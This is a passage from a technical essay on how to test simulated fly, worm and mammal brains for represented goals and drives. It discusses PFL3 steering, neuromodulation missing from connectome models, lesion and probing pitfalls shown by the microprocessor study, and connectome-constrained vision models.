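$$R-L=2\sin\delta\,\sin(G-H)$$

so a shift of 67.5° produces 92% of the turn signal that 90° would.

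For their full model, the team took the preferred angles of all 24 cells from the connectome and kept the other fitted values. With a heading of 30° and a goal of 90°, this model gives average rates of about 19 Hz on the right and 9 Hz on the left, so the fly again turns right. The full model subtracts left from right, as the simplified version does, but the published graphs plot the result against heading minus goal, $H-G$, which flips the sine curve vertically. The curve slopes down through zero at the goal, so a fly heading to the right of its goal gets a negative signal and turns left.

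The model explained 95% of the variance in the cells' average firing rates, but only about 30% of the variance in individual cells' rates over 20 ms intervals, probably because the neurons fire irregularly. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion about PFL3 in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*. They also found that the goal's effect on a cell's response to heading appeared in its spikes but not in its membrane voltage. This suggests that the cell first adds its inputs and that the bend in the curve comes from how voltage turns into spikes.

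The sine is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so a fly that relied on PFL3 neurons alone would turn slowly there. Real flies turn fast, which Westeinde and colleagues attribute to related neurons called PFL2 that are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When they activated PFL2 neurons, flies turned faster, often in an unpredictable direction. A simulated fly without working PFL2 neurons might respond slowly to a 180° jump even if it had a goal.

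### Blocking the comparison

If PFL3 neurons steer the fly, activating those on one side should make it turn to that side. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that it did in 92% of trials. Strongly activating PFL1 neurons, which look similar but have different connections, had no such effect. When a fly turned on its own, a difference between left and right PFL3 activity appeared about 100 ms before the turn.

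Silencing the neurons was harder, because the available genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24. A fly could still hold some directions with the remaining neurons, so the team had to test each fly on several directions. They blew air at the fly for 30 seconds from one of six directions relative to the bar, and it walked into the wind. Then they switched off the air and made the bar jump by 180°, so a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way. Normal flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from relative to the bar, and some did so for all six directions.

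Flies with silenced PFL3 neurons succeeded in 0.55 to 1.33 fewer directions on average than control flies. The model predicted a loss of about this size when the team removed 7 to 17 of its cells. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because two of the four comparisons with control flies were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The team also silenced the compass neurons. These flies still walked into the wind while it blew, but they didn't return to that direction after it stopped. So flies can walk upwind simply by reacting to the wind, but they need the compass to keep the same direction without it.

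### Remembering the edge of an odour

A fly that keeps one bearing for minutes has an unusually simple goal. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied flies whose goal kept changing. The flies walked on a ball in the dark, with a steady wind, and could enter a virtual corridor that smelled of vinegar. They followed its edge instead of staying inside. They left the odour after about 5 seconds on average, wandered in clean air and then came back.

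Nothing in the clean air indicates which way the odour is. The wind gives the fly a sense of direction, but it blows the same way on both sides of the corridor. The flies evidently remembered which direction had previously taken them back to the odour, because when the researchers removed a slanting corridor while flies were outside it, they kept walking in that direction, some for hundreds of millimetres.

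The researchers then recorded EPG and FC2 neurons together in six flies, sometimes moving the corridor away to make the return longer. The compass followed the fly's heading. Outside the odour, the FC2 bump began to point toward the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. This delay fits the laser experiment, in which flies also took time to turn toward a new FC2 signal. Silencing either type of neuron made flies worse at following the corridor.

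However, FC2 activity followed the fly's heading inside the odour, and the team found no sign that it represented the direction in which the fly would leave. A probe that always treated FC2 activity as the goal would therefore indicate that a fly inside the odour wants to go wherever it is facing. The fly may have a goal there that other neurons represent, or it may just react by turning upwind. Experimenters have to separate heading from goal again in each new situation, even with neurons that passed the test before.

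Siliciano and colleagues also estimated how quickly the remembered direction changes. In their model of the behavior, each entry into the odour updates a memory $\mathbf m$, in mm per second, by

$$\mathbf m\leftarrow 0.727\,\mathbf m+0.437\,\hat{\mathbf v}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf v}$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of entry. After two entries, the old memory has about 53% of its former strength. Real flies seemed to update even faster. The researchers suspect that changeable synapses in the fan-shaped body store the direction. If so, a simulation with fixed connections could follow a direction that an experimenter supplied, but it couldn't learn where the edge was.

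### A procedure for a simulated brain

The experiments on flies translate into four steps for a simulated fly with a body, a screen and a working compass.

1. **Dissociate.** Let the fly walk until it keeps a bearing. Save its state, make two copies and jump the bar by 90° for only one of them. Look for neurons whose activity stays the same in both copies even though the headings now differ. Repeat this with other bearings, and discard neurons whose activity never changes, since they can't specify a direction.
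2. **Decode.** Give each remaining neuron $k$ an angle $\theta_k$, treat its activity $a_k$ as the length of an arrow in that direction, and add the arrows. The direction of the sum is the estimated goal, $\hat G=\arg\sum_k a_k e^{i\theta_k}$. Fit the angles on some bearings and test them on others, including moments just after a jump. Check the alignment of the compass separately for each fly.
3. **Move the signal.** Impose the activity that stands for a different bearing, starting from several headings. The fly should turn toward the new bearing, stop turning when it gets there and return to it after another jump. As a control, impose equally strong activity in a scrambled pattern.
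4. **Block the readout.** Silence the neurons that compare heading with goal. The fly should still be able to walk and turn, and the goal signal should still be there, but the fly should no longer correct its course.

The steps have to go together, because several kinds of signal can pass one of them.

| Signal | When the bar jumps by 90° | When an experimenter changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Moves by 90° | Fly turns, and may settle on a new course |
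| Goal | Stays | Fly settles on a new course |
| Copy of the goal that has no effect | Stays | Nothing happens |
| Turn command | Appears until the fly is back on course | Fly turns for as long as the command lasts |

Changing the heading signal can put the fly on a new course because the fly turns until its compass matches its goal again. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes an experiment that made such a change by stimulating PEN1 neurons, which carry information about the fly's turning speed to the compass, while recording the steering neuron DNa02. In a simulation, one could do the same and check that the goal signal does not change.

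A simulation also removes some practical problems. An experimenter can silence all 24 PFL3 neurons while recording FC2, whereas the wind experiment measured only behavior. In the laser experiment, even the weak imaging light seemed to activate some FC2 neurons between trials, but recording from a simulation doesn't have to affect its neurons.

The third step should cover the whole circle of directions. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, built several steering circuits and gave them goals that changed at random. One circuit had compass neurons for only part of the circle but seemed to follow its goal fairly well. When the goal instead moved slowly through all directions, the circuit got stuck at two headings, near 60° and 240°.

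The behavior reveals little about the wiring. Their other circuits that could follow the changing goal included one with just three compass neurons, three goal neurons and six steering neurons, and one with deliberately irregular connections. A simulation that passed all four steps would represent a bearing, but might not do so the way a fly does. To check, an experimenter would have to compare each type of neuron in the simulation with recordings of the same type in real flies.

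### How much of the circuit the models reproduce

Models based on the connectome have reproduced the comparison between heading and goal. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) suggested from the wiring that PFL3 neurons could steer a fly toward a goal. The 2024 model by Mussells Pires and colleagues used the wiring to set each cell's preferred angles. Given FC2 activity recorded from real flies, it predicted the flies' average turning well. Mitchell and Webb also simulated the circuit and found that it followed a changing goal through the full circle.

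In both cases the goal came from outside the model. The same is true of a recent model of insect scanning behavior, *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, in which the modellers set the goal to a fixed angle and calculated the bumps with a formula. Other models differ from the fly's wiring. For example, *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* uses a simpler pattern of connections to the steering neurons.

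A much harder test would be whether a whole-brain simulation can form its own FC2 bump, keep it after the bar jumps and steer by it through PFL3. The whole-brain models of Shiu, Asis and Minnick and their colleagues are mostly given tastes, odours and looming objects as stimuli, and a fly can respond to all of these without a stored bearing. In Minnick's model, a hand-written rule also steers the fly toward odours, so an FC2 signal might not reach the legs even if the model produced one.

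The assumptions in such models could also cause trouble. About 80% of the heading input to PFL3 comes through cells called Δ7, according to Westeinde and colleagues, and these cells release glutamate, which mostly inhibits. In Shiu's model, neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibition can convey a heading only if the PFL3 neurons are already receiving excitation, perhaps from FC2. A model that treats glutamate as excitatory, as Jin's does, could have a stranger problem. If the compass still worked and the Δ7 input dominated, the heading term would change sign, and with it the turn signal:

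$$R-L=-2\sin(G-H)$$

The fly would then steer away from its goal and settle on the opposite bearing. An observer would record a steady course and infer a goal that is off by 180°. Training might correct the error in Jin's model, since it adjusts some values for each neuron.

Even with the right signs, the simulation may lack the bearing of the fly that supplied the connectome. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. The lasting memory may therefore be in the strengths of synapses onto FC2 neurons or in molecules inside those neurons, and synapse counts might reveal neither. The connectome that Hulse and colleagues analysed also omits direct electrical contacts between neurons and links that work through neuropeptides. For now, an experimenter would probably have to set the FC2 bump by hand and test whether the rest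 of the circuit responds correctly.

### Why the fly keeps its bearing

A bearing that passed all four steps would be a represented goal, but we still wouldn't know why the fly keeps it. Flies in these experiments typically hold a course when they are hungry and hot. In earlier work, they had gone 8 to 16 hours without food and walked at 34 °C. A fly on a bearing of 140° might be looking for food or trying to escape the heat, and its FC2 bump could be in the same place either way.

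The same question applies to the direction to the edge of an odour. FC2 activity represents that direction, but a starved fly presumably follows the edge because it leads to food. A fly also holds its course more firmly at some moments than at others. Westeinde and colleagues saw flies correct some jumps vigorously and ignore others, and suggest that the brain adjusts how strongly a stored goal affects steering. Hunger or some other drive might control that adjustment, and an experimenter who recorded only the goal's direction would miss it.

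## Drives that a wiring diagram leaves out

A fly that has just eaten may ignore a smell that it would have followed an hour earlier. Its wiring has hardly changed in that hour, but its chemistry has. Neuropeptides and hormones spread through the tissue and affect any neuron with a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse leads to it. A neuron's receptors depend on which genes it is using. Learning can also strengthen or weaken synapses without changing their number, which is what most models take from the connectome.

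In the brain model of Shiu and colleagues, the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ is a sign times the number of synapses times a constant. A simple way to add chemistry would be

$$w_{j,i}=s_j\,n_{j,i}\,W_{\text{syn}}\left(1+\sum_k r_{i,k}\,c_k\right)$$

where $c_k$ is the amount of chemical $k$ around the neuron, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_{i,k}$ is the effect of that chemical through the receptors of neuron $i$. Suppose a connection has 100 synapses and $r$ is −0.8 for some hunger peptide. In a fed animal with none of the peptide, the connection has its full strength. In a starved animal with the maximum amount, it acts like a connection with 20 synapses. If $r$ were −1.5, it would act like 50 synapses of the opposite sign. The connectome supplies only $n$, and the model of Shiu and colleagues in effect sets every $r$ to zero.

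Chemistry can reverse the expected sign of a connection. The worm's temperature-sensing AFD neurons have the machinery to inhibit a neuron called AIY with glutamate. But Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that AFD excites AIY because of a neuropeptide. A modeller who counted glutamate as inhibitory would give this connection the wrong sign.

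### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, so the worm is a good animal for measuring how well wiring predicts activity. Randi and colleagues made its neurons sensitive to light and stimulated them one at a time, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds every 30 seconds, while recording activity throughout the head. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

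The team also simulated the experiment from the connectome. The simulation let signals travel along every wired path, including indirect ones, and took the signs of the connections from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in real worms. Across all pairs, however, R² was negative, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The team then fitted the strength and sign of each wired connection to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

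To see whether signals outside the wiring were responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other modulators. Fewer of their neurons responded to one another, and the responses agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. So neuropeptides and similar chemicals explain part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other unknown properties.

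The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but in normal worms all three responded strongly. In the mutants, their responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. Another 53 pairs of neurons were connected in normal worms but not in mutants, so they may communicate only through such chemicals. Neuropeptides are better known for slow effects, but these signals were about as fast as the others, so a modeller can't safely treat all of them as a background that changes over minutes.

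In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) estimated how many such links the worm could have. They combined a list of which peptides activate which receptors with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and assumed that peptides travel only between neurons whose fibres share a bundle. About 34% of all possible connections between neurons could carry a peptide signal, compared with 2.5% that have synapses. When they let peptides travel further, within the same region of the body, the figure rose to 44%. Only about 5% of the shorter-range peptide links join neurons that also have a chemical synapse between them, so the wiring is a poor guide to where the peptides act. Nobody knows how many of these potential peptide links are active at any given moment.

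Neither map shows what motivates the worm. Randi and colleagues held their worms still and did not compare hungry worms with fed ones. The worms were also less healthy than normal ones, crawling at about 0.02 mm per second before the experiment instead of the usual 0.15. But the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, sometimes even with the opposite sign, probably in part because the worm's internal state had changed. The team suggests looking for connections that work only in certain states.

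### How hunger switches on a memory

Trained flies follow a sugar-linked odour when they are hungry but mostly ignore it when they are fed. Krashes and colleagues (2009) investigated why in *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila*. When they stimulated neurons that release neuropeptide F (NPF), which is related to the mammalian peptide NPY, fed flies used their food memories as if they were starved. Good performance depended on NPF receptors in just six dopamine neurons that connect to the mushroom body.

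These neurons, called MP1, keep the fly from using the memory unless NPF inhibits them. *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* describes the reverse experiment, in which hungry flies stopped using the memory when researchers activated MP1 during testing. A fed fly therefore still remembers where the sugar was but doesn't act on the memory. The number of neurons is less certain than the effect, since a later review, *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*, counts two pairs of MP1 neurons instead of six cells.

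Perisse, Owald and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, traced the effect one step further, to an inhibitory neuron type called MVP2. It responds more strongly to odours in hungry flies, and it inhibits output neurons that would otherwise make the fly avoid the odour. When the researchers artificially activated MVP2, even fed flies used their food memories. The table shows the whole chain, with a guess about what would happen in a connectome model without NPF, whose neurons are silent until excited.

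| Step | Hungry fly | Fed fly | Such a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPF signal | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| MP1 neurons | Inhibited | Active | Silent |
| MVP2 response to odour | Strong | Weaker | Probably strong |
| Food memory | Used | Mostly not used | Probably always used |

Without a hunger signal, the model might behave like a fly that is always hungry. If an experimenter fed it and it still approached the odour, this would look like a habit, even though the original fly would have stopped.

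The same dopamine neurons also teach flies to avoid odours that come with punishment. High activity in them could mean that the fly is learning to avoid something or that it is full, so a researcher who knew only one of these roles would misread the recording. The simulated flies that learn from punishment, described earlier, use dopamine only as a teaching signal.

Mammals have a comparable switch in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate the body. Some of its neurons produce a peptide called AgRP and become more active when a mouse needs food. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) made these neurons sensitive to light. Activating only about 800 of them made mice eat voraciously within minutes, even though the light did not change the wiring. The effect grew with the number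 of light-sensitive neurons and the frequency of the light pulses. Activating the neurons did not make the mice drink.

Hunger normally depends in large part on hormones. Ghrelin from the stomach excites AgRP neurons, and leptin from fat tissue inhibits them. A full mouse connectome would include these neurons and their synapses, but tracing the synapses backwards would never lead to the stomach or the fat, because the hormones travel in the blood.

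### What models omit and what researchers are adding

Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. Part of the reason is a lack of data, since measuring neuromodulators across a whole brain is even harder than recording its neurons. Researchers also don't know how much of this chemistry a faithful emulation needs.

According to Eon Systems, a living fly's response to a given input depends on hunger, fullness, arousal, mating, egg-laying, recent experience and learning, and the company's virtual fly largely lacks these influences. An evaluator can use this list to decide which tests to skip for now. For example, there is little point in testing whether the virtual fly values a place to lay eggs if nothing in it corresponds to being ready to lay them.

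*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the worm neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The modellers stimulated the model's neurons one at a time and compared the results with the map of measured signals from Randi's team. Such a comparison can reveal a connection with the wrong sign, but it can't reveal a missing hunger signal unless someone also measures the map in hungry and fed worms.

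A more general approach is to label molecules in the tissue before imaging it. Kording and colleagues concede that a snapshot of dead tissue can't show which modulators were acting at the time. But receptors and the machinery for making and removing modulators could indicate how each neuron would change between states. In the formula above, the images would help estimate $r$, but $c$ would have to come from another source. The paired datasets that Kording and colleagues want would therefore have to cover different chemical conditions. They suggest an early test in the worm to see whether molecular labels improve on predictions from the known wiring.

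A simulated body could supply the hormone levels, and a new map shows where the nervous system connects to the organs that body would contain. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) traced the brain and nerve cord of one adult fly together, including cells that release hormones and neurons that lead to internal organs. These cells, like motor neurons, are influenced mainly by sensory neurons from the same part of the body. The researchers estimated influence by simulating how signals spread through the wiring.

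The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* describes one cluster of neurons that combines vision, touch and hormone-releasing cells and strongly influences the neurons for walking. The team predicts that the cluster controls responses to threats, perhaps by releasing stored energy for an escape. A modeller could use the wiring diagram to simulate a threat triggering the release of a hormone. How the hormone then travels through the body and changes neurons' responses depends on circulation and receptors, so the modeller would need other data to simulate those steps.

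### When a negative result is about the model

A simulation of one of the rats from Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment could have the rat's memories of the lever and the disgusting salt solution but be unable to register a lack of salt. If an experimenter lowered the salt in its simulated blood, it would keep avoiding the lever. The living rat had a motive to seek salt when it lacked it, even before anyone had seen it do so. The simulation would have lost that motive with no visible change in its ordinary behavior, so the experimenter would naturally but wrongly conclude that the rat didn't value salt in any state.

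Positive and negative results therefore deserve different treatment. Suppose a test detects a goal 90% of the time when the simulation has it, and never reports a goal that the simulation lacks. Suppose also that we start with a 50% chance that the animal had the goal. If we are 95% confident that the simulation would have copied it, a negative result lowers that chance to about 13%. If we are only 10% confident, the chance falls to about 48%, so we have learned almost nothing about the animal. The test may still have correctly found that the simulation lacks the goal.

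An experimenter can do better by first checking that the drive works. The experiments on MP1 and MVP2 provide a way to do this in the fly. After training, the experimenter silences the simulated MP1 neurons in one copy of the fly, as NPF would, and activates them in another, then tests whether each copy approaches the odour. If only the first approaches, the circuit that responds to hunger works, and the simulation needs only a signal to control it. If both approach, the fault is downstream of MP1, perhaps because the model treats dopamine as simple excitation, so MP1 can't suppress the approach.

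For drives that nobody has traced to particular neurons, the experimenter could run the test under many chemical settings and see whether the goal appears in any of them. But with thousands of adjustable receptor effects, the simulated fly will probably seek almost any goal under some combination. The experimenter should therefore take the settings from measurements of living animals in known states, and fix them before looking at the result. The experimenter should also test shuffled wiring the same number of times.

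### Copying the cortex before the drives

A simulation of a mammal or person could be missing whole brain regions. A comment under the forum post *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation* argues that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is probably the easiest part to get working. The cortex is relatively uniform, and it is easier to check whether a model solves problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. But one of the main reasons to trust an emulated person is that the copy would contain whatever produces caring, love and wisdom in people. That reason would not apply to a copy that had a working cortex but lacked most of the systems that steer it.

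Nobody has copied a mammal's cortex, so this is a prediction about the order in which the technology will develop. Current maps give it some support. Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the detailed maps of mammalian cortex cover only small fragments and omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. The fly models can't settle the matter because their maps cover the whole brain at once, so they lack the chemistry everywhere rather than particular regions.

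A cortex without these systems might do nothing, like a chess program with no position to analyze, or it might keep pursuing aims that the person had learned, with no hunger, fear or affection to change them. The person's habits and knowledge could make such a copy convincing in conversation, so an evaluator might overlook the missing drives for a long time.

Marblestone and Payne draw a hopeful conclusion from the same gap. They want maps of entire mammalian brains, partly because the circuits for reward and social behavior might help researchers design better rewards for AI systems. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, also favours mapping. According to a reader's review of the post, Byrnes argues that connectomes would reveal more about the brain's systems for reward and motivation than about how it learns, and so would help more with making AI safe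 than with making it powerful. Byrnes hopes researchers will understand the cortex later rather than sooner. Byrnes considers it unrealistic to expect emulations before human-level AI, though they are appealing because people would roughly know what they were getting.

Mapping the deep structures would help an evaluator know at least which drives to test for. However, the hypothalamus, the region Byrnes most wants information about, relies heavily on neuropeptides and hormones, so a map of synapses alone would probably be less informative there than elsewhere. His argument would be stronger if the map also included molecular labels.

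### Inferring the missing parts or training them

A more optimistic view is that researchers can infer much of what a connectome leaves out. The post *Straightforward Steps* proposes predicting a neuron's electrical properties from its shape and the genes it uses. Its author, who has no formal training in most of the subject, found full models for only 107 cells and only one study that had made such predictions from shape. That study used 104 neurons and had some success. A commenter replied that researchers might need to measure each type of neuron instead of billions of individual cells, since a study of gene activity across the mouse brain had found a few thousand types.

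Some evidence supports this view. Kording and colleagues cite work showing that the size of a synapse and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial part of its strength, at least for some types. They also warn that synapses that look alike can behave differently. For drives, the approach would work best if a neuron's type determined its receptors. The modeller could then look up how AgRP neurons respond to leptin and apply the result to all of them. An individual animal's learned preferences would be much harder to recover, because they may depend on the strengths of individual synapses.

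Machine learning offers a quicker way to fill the gaps, but it creates a different risk. Critics of emulation research argue that training a model to be competent is much easier than making it human in the ways that matter. Training gave the digital sphinx a lifelike walk, and it could similarly turn an incomplete copy of a person into a capable system whose motives came partly from the training.

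Suppose a modeller doesn't know how hunger should affect a simulated fly and trains the missing parameters by rewarding the fly for keeping its energy high. The fly might learn to sit on the sugar permanently. Real flies leave food to mate, lay eggs or escape, so the training would have given the simulation a motive that real flies lack. A false motive could be much harder to recognise in a simulated person, because the evaluator wouldn't have thousands of identical people for comparison.

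Training the model to match recordings of a living animal avoids an explicit reward for eating, but the drives may still be wrong. If all the recordings came from fed mice, a model with no hunger at all could match them perfectly. The modeller should therefore keep all the data from one state out of the training, for instance by fitting the model to fed mice and testing whether it predicts what they do after a day without food. The evaluator could also ask for several versions of the model, with the gaps filled using different objectives or data. If a motive appears in only one version, it probably came from the way the modeller trained that version. A motive that appears in all of them is more likely to have been copied from the animal, provided it disappears when the same training starts from shuffled wiring.

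## Testing analysis methods where every part can be inspected

An evaluator can read every voltage and cut any connection in a simulated animal's brain, which nobody can do in a living one. Even with this access, the animal's goals may be hard to find. We can check how well the usual methods of neuroscience work with full access by applying them to a machine whose workings people already know.

### A microprocessor running three games

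*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, an early processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced its wiring, much as researchers trace a connectome. Their map of its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, is accurate enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of one animal and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

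Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out (for example, by adding two numbers), and fetches the next one. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. A game is a long list of such instructions, so Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in what is in memory, not in the chip's wiring.

The researchers disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference, and losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong does a small general job, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game and not for the others. If we followed the logic of many lesion studies, we would wrongly call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

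If silencing a neuron in a simulated fly stops the fly from going to sugar, the obvious control is to check that it still walks, grooms and drinks. Passing this control would not show that the neuron is specific to seeking sugar. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong from starting would pass the equivalent control, because the other two games still start without it, even though the transistor's function is not specific to Donkey Kong.

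Jonas and Kording also counted each moment when a transistor switched on as a "spike", and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present as examples had a direct role in setting it. Their tuning probably reflected different stages of the game. A neuron that fires more near sugar could mislead researchers in the same way, for example if it fires more because the fly slows down there.

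Correlations were no more informative. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet assuming that they acted independently gave very poor predictions of how often many of them switched on together. Neuroscientists often take the same pattern in brain recordings as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Some methods found true facts. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict another region's activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed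 that the chip works by repeatedly fetching and carrying out instructions.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain in several ways. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and they work more slowly but do much more in parallel. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts than a fly's brain.

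Other critics blame the way the researchers used the methods. Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, argue that the analysis lacked a hypothesis. Someone who suspected that the chip does arithmetic could have looked for circuits that add two binary digits. Krauss and Schilling also think that testing one verbal hypothesis after another isn't enough, and want researchers to build working models that perform the task.

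The search for the fly's goal signal was closer to what these critics recommend. The researchers predicted that a goal signal would stay still when the fly's surroundings turned and that moving the signal would change the fly's course, and they tested both predictions. So the microprocessor study is a stronger argument against collecting data and hoping for a pattern than against experiments like this one. However, a hypothesis about goals is harder to form for an unfamiliar brain, where researchers may not know what the equivalent of an adder is.

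*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes a stricter test of understanding. Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to use a short description of it to name a smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some desired way, without trying every possible change. For a simulated fly, the task might be to make it seek water instead of sugar by changing as few neurons as possible. Replacing the whole brain would also work, but it wouldn't show any understanding of the circuit.

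Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no computer program can solve all such problems. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its outputs have a given nontrivial property. The result doesn't rule out success with a particular circuit, and they solve the problem for some simple ones, including a toy version of the brain's reward network. But the result does suggest that no universal procedure can take any simulated brain and return the changes that would redirect it.

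*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) suggests testing analysis methods on trained artificial neural networks. These resemble brains more than a chip does, because each unit adds up weighted inputs from many others and the network processes information in parallel. Researchers can record and change everything in a trained network, but they usually don't know how it solves its task. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the answer may steer an analysis toward it without noticing. Researchers can still judge a method by whether its explanation predicts the results of new experiments.

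Studies of artificial networks have cast doubt on neuroscientists' long-standing use of strong, clean tuning as a sign that a neuron is important for the task. According to Lindsay, several studies found that tuning matters much less than expected in trained networks, and that strong tuning can even go along with worse performance.

### Information that nothing uses

A probe can read a variable from a brain that makes no use of it. Suppose two neurons in a simulated fly have the activities

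$$x_1=s+w,\qquad x_2=s-w$$

where $s$ is the strength of a sugar smell and $w$ is the position of some water, positive on the left and negative on the right. Suppose also that the fly's walking speed is $x_1+x_2$, which equals $2s$. A probe can calculate the position of the water exactly, as half of $x_1-x_2$. An evaluator might conclude that the fly is tracking water, although the water has no effect on its speed.

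The evaluator has to intervene to find out whether the fly uses the information. Ablation removes a neuron's activity, and patching replaces it with activity from another run. The table starts with $s=3$ and $w=1$. The patches come from a run with the same sugar smell but with the water on the other side, so $w=-1$.

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 |
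| Ablate neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Patch both neurons | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Only the intervention in the last row changes the water's position alone, and its result correctly indicates that the water doesn't matter. Patching one neuron alone slows the fly down, only because the water's effects on the two neurons no longer cancel. Ablating that neuron slows the fly even more, mainly because this removes half of the sugar signal. So a careless intervention can make an unused variable look important.

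*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difference between information that researchers can decode from a brain and information that the brain uses. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

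Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a neuron does. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches that stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region, but recover after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region probably disturbs other circuits that produce the song. A simulation with fixed connections might never recover, so the region would appear essential.

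Ablating parts one at a time can also miss a part that stores a goal. Before a delayed movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain predicts what the mouse will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its planning activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover in time for the movement. Each side can evidently restore the other. If a simulated animal stored a goal in two places, ablating either copy alone might change nothing, and an evaluator who tested them separately could wrongly rule out both. Testing pairs helps, but the number of combinations grows fast with the number of neurons. A group of 24 neurons has 276 pairs and about 16.8 million possible subsets.

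### A fly's visual system in fifty versions

A model of the fly's motion vision is a more realistic test case, because it combines a connectome with training. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built it from 64 cell types and 721 repeating columns, which correspond to the facets of the eye. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

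$$\tau_i\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-v_i+V_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\max(0,v_j)+I_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is its time constant, $V_i$ its resting voltage and $I_i$ its input from light. The weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ combines a sign, a synapse count and the strength of one synapse, as in the brain model of Shiu and colleagues. Most of these neurons don't fire spikes in living flies, so the model lets their activity vary smoothly.

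The connectome supplies the synapse counts, but not the time constants, resting voltages or synaptic strengths. Neurons of the same type share these values. There are 64 cell types, but one large type counts as two units, so the model has 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. It also has 604 synaptic strengths, one for each pair of connected types, for a total of 734 free parameters.

Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by training the model to estimate movement in clips from an animated film. A small decoder network produced the estimate from the neurons' activity at the present moment only, so it couldn't detect movement on its own. The researchers repeated the training to get 50 versions with the same wiring but different parameters.

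Training used no neural recordings, yet the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types with a known preference for light or dark, the median prediction across the versions was correct. The Transmitter reports that Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier later found cells whose recorded responses did not match such predictions.

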